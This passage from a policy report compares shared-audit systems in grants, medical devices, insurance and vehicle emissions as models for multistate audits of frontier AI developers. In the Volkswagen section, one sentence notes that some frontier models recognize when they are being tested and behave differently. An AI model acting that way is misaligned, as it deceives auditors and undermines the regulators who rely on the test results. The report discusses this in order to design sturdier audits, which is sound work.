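Suppose a city spends $3 million from each of the federal departments of transportation, housing and education. It hires an accounting firm or a government auditor to review its accounts and test whether it followed the rules of its main grant programs. The city then files the report with the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a database that all three departments can use.

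If the report gives the education department the information it needs, the department must rely on that report. The department can still order another audit, but it has to check the clearinghouse first, build on the work already done and pay the full cost. Having to pay gives officials a reason to ask whether they need the extra information.

The best evidence on the quality of these audits is the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007). Federal and state reviewers drew a random sample of 208 audits from the 38,523 that the clearinghouse had accepted in one year, and examined the auditors' working papers. They estimated that 48.6% of all the audits were acceptable, 16.0% were of limited reliability and 35.5% were unacceptable. In most of the unacceptable audits, the working papers contained no evidence that the auditor had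 done the work behind at least one important conclusion. Some auditors said they had done the work but hadn't written it down.

Of the audits of large organizations, those that spent at least $50 million in federal awards, 63.5% were acceptable, compared with 48.2% of the rest. The acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal money in the sample, because a few very large organizations spent most of it. But 24% of the audits of large organizations were unacceptable, so the size of frontier developers would not guarantee acceptable audits.

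There has been no government-wide study since then, according to *Single Audits* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In December 2024, Congress ordered a new study through the *Financial Management Risk Reduction Act* (2025), which requires it by December 2027 and every six years after that, but authorizes no extra money. By mid-February 2026, the budget office still hadn't told GAO which agency would lead the study.

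More recent but narrower evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General (2025), which reviewed 58 audits in 2024, 35 of them single audits, and found deficiencies in 45. Its staff found deficiencies in 28 of the 41 audits for which they read only the report, and in all 17 for which they also read the working papers. The office chose the audits by judgment rather than at random, so these figures don't show how common deficient audits are, but they do suggest that a regulator who reads only the final report will miss many deficiencies.

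Even a sound audit achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it finds. GAO found that in 2021 grant recipients still hadn't fixed 213 problems that auditors had first reported in 2015 or earlier. The clearinghouse also couldn't identify organizations that had failed to file a required audit. The 2024 law requires agencies to look for these organizations, and the first list is due to Congress by December 23, 2026.

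Some of the details could change. The budget office has proposed turning its guidance on federal grants into regulations, though Congress has barred it from finalizing them before December 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Five countries and one factory visit

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one audit of a factory serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators began planning it in 2012 and ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016.

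Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a company that makes insulin pumps for Australia, Canada and the United States would hire a private firm from the program's approved list. In one visit, the firm inspects the factory against ISO 13485, an international standard for managing the quality of medical devices, and checks any additional rules of those three countries. The program creates no new requirements, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). The audit firm decides whether to issue a certificate, and each regulator then uses the firm's report to make its own decision.

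The regulators use the reports differently:

- **Canada** requires certification under the program before it will license a device, according to TÜV NORD's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, a page from one of the audit firms.
- **The United States** accepts the report in place of a routine inspection, but FDA's *Use of MDSAP* notes that the agency still inspects factories for other reasons.
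- **Australia** usually doesn't repeat the audit but reserves the right to, according to TGA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, from the country's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration.
- **Japan** may review documents remotely instead of visiting the factory.

The five regulators approve audit firms jointly. They assess each firm's offices and observe some of its audits over a four-year cycle. This process tests competence much better than California's registry of AI auditors will. However, manufacturers still choose and pay the audit firms.

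By July 2026, the program covered more than 7,500 factories in 83 countries, and 17 audit firms had done over 35,000 audits, according to Ramakrishna (2026), in *Medical Device TGA Update*. Those numbers show that the program is popular with manufacturers and regulators, but not that the audits are good. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* reports that the pilot was judged a success, but the judgment came from the regulators' own governing council and so wasn't independent.

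Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has found gaps in shared audit reports. Its examples from July 2020 include reports that wrongly left out Australian requirements, skipped critical processes such as sterilization, or gave too little evidence (TGA, 2020). Some gaps arose because a manufacturer made changes after the audit, such as adding a new sterilization supplier. Australia could deal with these gaps because it had kept the right to do its own audits.

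### State insurance departments that grade each other

States regulate most insurance in the United States, so an insurer that operates in 40 states could have 40 departments examining its finances. But each state's law lets its insurance department accept an examination by the insurer's home state if the home state's department was accredited at the time.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, runs the accreditation program. It began after several large insurers failed in the 1980s and a congressional inquiry exposed weaknesses in state regulation. According to NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026), a state must adopt certain model laws or something substantially similar to be accredited, including a requirement that insurers have annual audits by independent accountants. It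 must also show that its department has competent staff and carries out proper examinations.

Every five years, a team of experts, usually three to eight, visits the department for several days, reads its examination files and interviews its staff. A committee of regulators from around the country then decides whether to renew the accreditation. The committee also reviews each state annually and can put a department on probation or suspend or revoke its accreditation.

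Insurance accreditation goes further than the device program because states rely on each other's officials, not only on private auditors they have jointly approved. It also gives state legislatures a reason to adopt similar laws without Congress forcing them to. A state that refused could lose its accreditation, and its insurers might then face examinations by other states.

NAIC has accredited the insurance departments of all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. That could mean that the program has brought every department up to a good standard, or that regulators are reluctant to fail their colleagues. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the committee discusses accreditation in private. NAIC claims the program saves millions of dollars by avoiding duplicate examinations, but gives no calculation.

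### Two standards for cars

The Clean Air Act reduces duplication by limiting the number of standards, not by providing for a shared audit. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California, which had severe smog and had started regulating cars before the federal government did. EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in deciding its standards were at least as protective as the federal ones, that the state doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they are inconsistent with the Act's rules on matters such as the time manufacturers need to comply.

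Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's vehicle emissions standards, but only if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore never have to design a third version of a car for a state like New York, beyond the federal and California versions.

Having two regulators also helped expose Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company had programmed diesel cars to recognize a laboratory test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. After university researchers measured much higher emissions on the road, California and EPA both pressed Volkswagen for an explanation and withheld approval of its next diesel models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Some frontier models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so an audit that always uses the same test is easy to fool, even if several regulators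 read the report.

The main weakness of the two-standard system is that the second standard depends on federal politics. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In December 2024, EPA approved a California rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. About a dozen states, including California, had adopted it.

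In 2025, Congress canceled that waiver and two others for trucks under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate overturn recent agency rules by a simple majority. Congress's auditors and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the waivers weren't the kind of rule the Act covers. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the procedure. The resolutions bar EPA from granting substantially the same waivers again unless Congress authorizes it.

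If Congress used this system for AI, developers would face a federal standard and perhaps a California one. New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline for incident reports or persuade California to adopt it. Illinois would lose its audit, because California doesn't require frontier developers to have one. The limit of two standards would work well only if Congress chose the right state to write the second one, and if later administrations didn't interfere with that state's standard.

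### Sharing the evidence without sharing the verdict

These arrangements use four methods, which need different amounts of trust. A shared report is the easiest to adopt, because regulators can read the same evidence and still disagree about it. Mutual acceptance, in which one regulator treats another's check as its own, saves more work but requires more trust. Accreditation gives regulators some grounds for that trust. A cap on the number of standards requires somebody with the power to overrule states that want a different standard.

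Illinois, California and New York could now share one report on the factual parts of Larch's Illinois audit, such as the length of its access list. Each state could decide for itself whether to sue.

Sharing an audit of the biology filter would be harder. The device regulators needed about five years to plan and test their program, even though they had an international standard to build on. Their shared audit also deals mainly with how a manufacturer manages quality, and each country still decides separately whether an insulin pump is safe enough to sell. The program is therefore a good precedent for sharing compliance audits but a weak one for sharing adequacy assessments.

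The two fields already overlap somewhat. Ramakrishna lists ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, among the evidence that Australia generally expects for medical software. But a medical device manufacturer has to state the device's intended purpose, so the auditor knows what to test. Larch's model can write poetry, fix software and answer questions about pathogens, so two competent assessors could spend a month on it and test almost entirely different things.

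States could share the results of those tests even if they don't agree on a passing score. The assessor would record every request it tried, the languages it used and how many requests the filter stopped. If the filter stopped a third of the French requests, Illinois might find that unacceptable, while another state might accept it because the information is easy to find elsewhere. Neither state would have to pay for the test again. If New York also wanted the test in Mandarin, it could follow the rule for federal grants and pay for that part itself. Under that rule, though, a state with a small budget might skip a test it needed.

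### Models that change after the audit

A factory audit can go out of date, for example when the factory changes its sterilization supplier, but a shared audit of a model would go out of date much faster because a developer can change its model or filter every week.

To deal with change, the device program has manufacturers audited repeatedly over a three-year cycle and lets regulators inspect at any time if they have cause for concern. When an audit firm finds a serious failing, fraud or a danger to the public, regulators receive a "five-day notice". Illinois's 30-day deadline for submitting the audit report is much slower, and the auditor has no duty to warn officials directly.

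A shared AI audit could borrow the quick notice and add a list of changes that reopen the audit, such as a new filter, a large increase in the model's capabilities or wider access to the weights. The auditor would then recheck only the affected parts. The list would need to be written carefully, because too many triggers would keep Larch under constant audit, and too few could let the company weaken its filter soon after an audit without a recheck.

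The insurance approach is also riskier for AI because models change often. An examiner can learn a lot about an insurer's finances from last year's accounts, but may learn little about a current AI model from last year's test. States that accept each other's audits would need to agree on when an audit expires.

### Too few auditors to waste

Sharing audits should help most where auditors are scarce. If only a few firms can assess a biology filter, it makes little sense for three states to have them repeat the same work. The states could also supervise those firms jointly. California, New York and Illinois would each struggle to hire people who can judge an assessment of biological risk, but together they might manage to observe a few audits a year, as the device regulators do.

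If a shared audit is wrong, every regulator that relies on it is misled. Federal agencies had been sharing single audits for two decades before the 2007 study found that about a third were unacceptable. A sensible precaution would be to spend some of the savings on independently repeating a sample of audits.

Accrediting each other's regulators would be harder. Insurance companies are based all over the country, so most states both examine insurers for others and rely on others' examinations, but most frontier developers are in California. If other states accepted the home state's audit, California's officials would in effect supervise the industry for everyone, and Illinois would get little in return except lower costs. Illinois would probably agree only if it could also read the full reports and send its own people when its officials were worried.

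### Reciprocity, model laws and compacts

The three frontier laws already accept some federal rules in place of their own, but none of them accepts another state's audit. If California adopted the audit that its November plan recommends, Illinois could amend its law to accept the result. Illinois would only have to decide whether California's auditor was independent enough and had checked the same requirements.

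The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines shared reports, federal licensing of assessors and a cap on the number of audit standards. Rep. Trahan's proposed revision would drop the cap, so shared reports and mutual acceptance would matter more.

States can also agree on a model law. New York and Illinois came close by copying much of California's wording, but insurance regulators have been more deliberate. In December 2023, their association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which about half the states have since issued. It tells insurers to keep a written program for managing their AI systems, including those they buy from other companies. The bulletin is guidance rather than law, which probably helped it spread quickly. Legislatures would have to pass a model law on frontier audits, and they tend to make changes, as New York and Illinois did to California's text.

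An interstate compact would bind the states more firmly, because it is a contract that each member state also enacts as law and none can rewrite alone. Most states belong to a compact for life insurance and similar products, which lets a company file a new product once with a joint commission instead of with every state. A compact for AI could create a commission that licenses auditors, receives a single report from each developer and keeps the unredacted version secure. States that wanted a stricter standard could adopt it separately and pay for any extra testing.

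The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts between states, but the Supreme Court has applied this only to compacts that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. A commission that licensed auditors and stored their reports might not need consent, because each state could already do those things alone. An administration hostile to state AI laws would probably argue that it does. Legislatures would also have to pass the same text and could amend it only together, a serious drawback when nobody yet knows the best way to test a biology filter. The states could reduce this problem by putting only the procedures in the compact and letting the commission update the tests.
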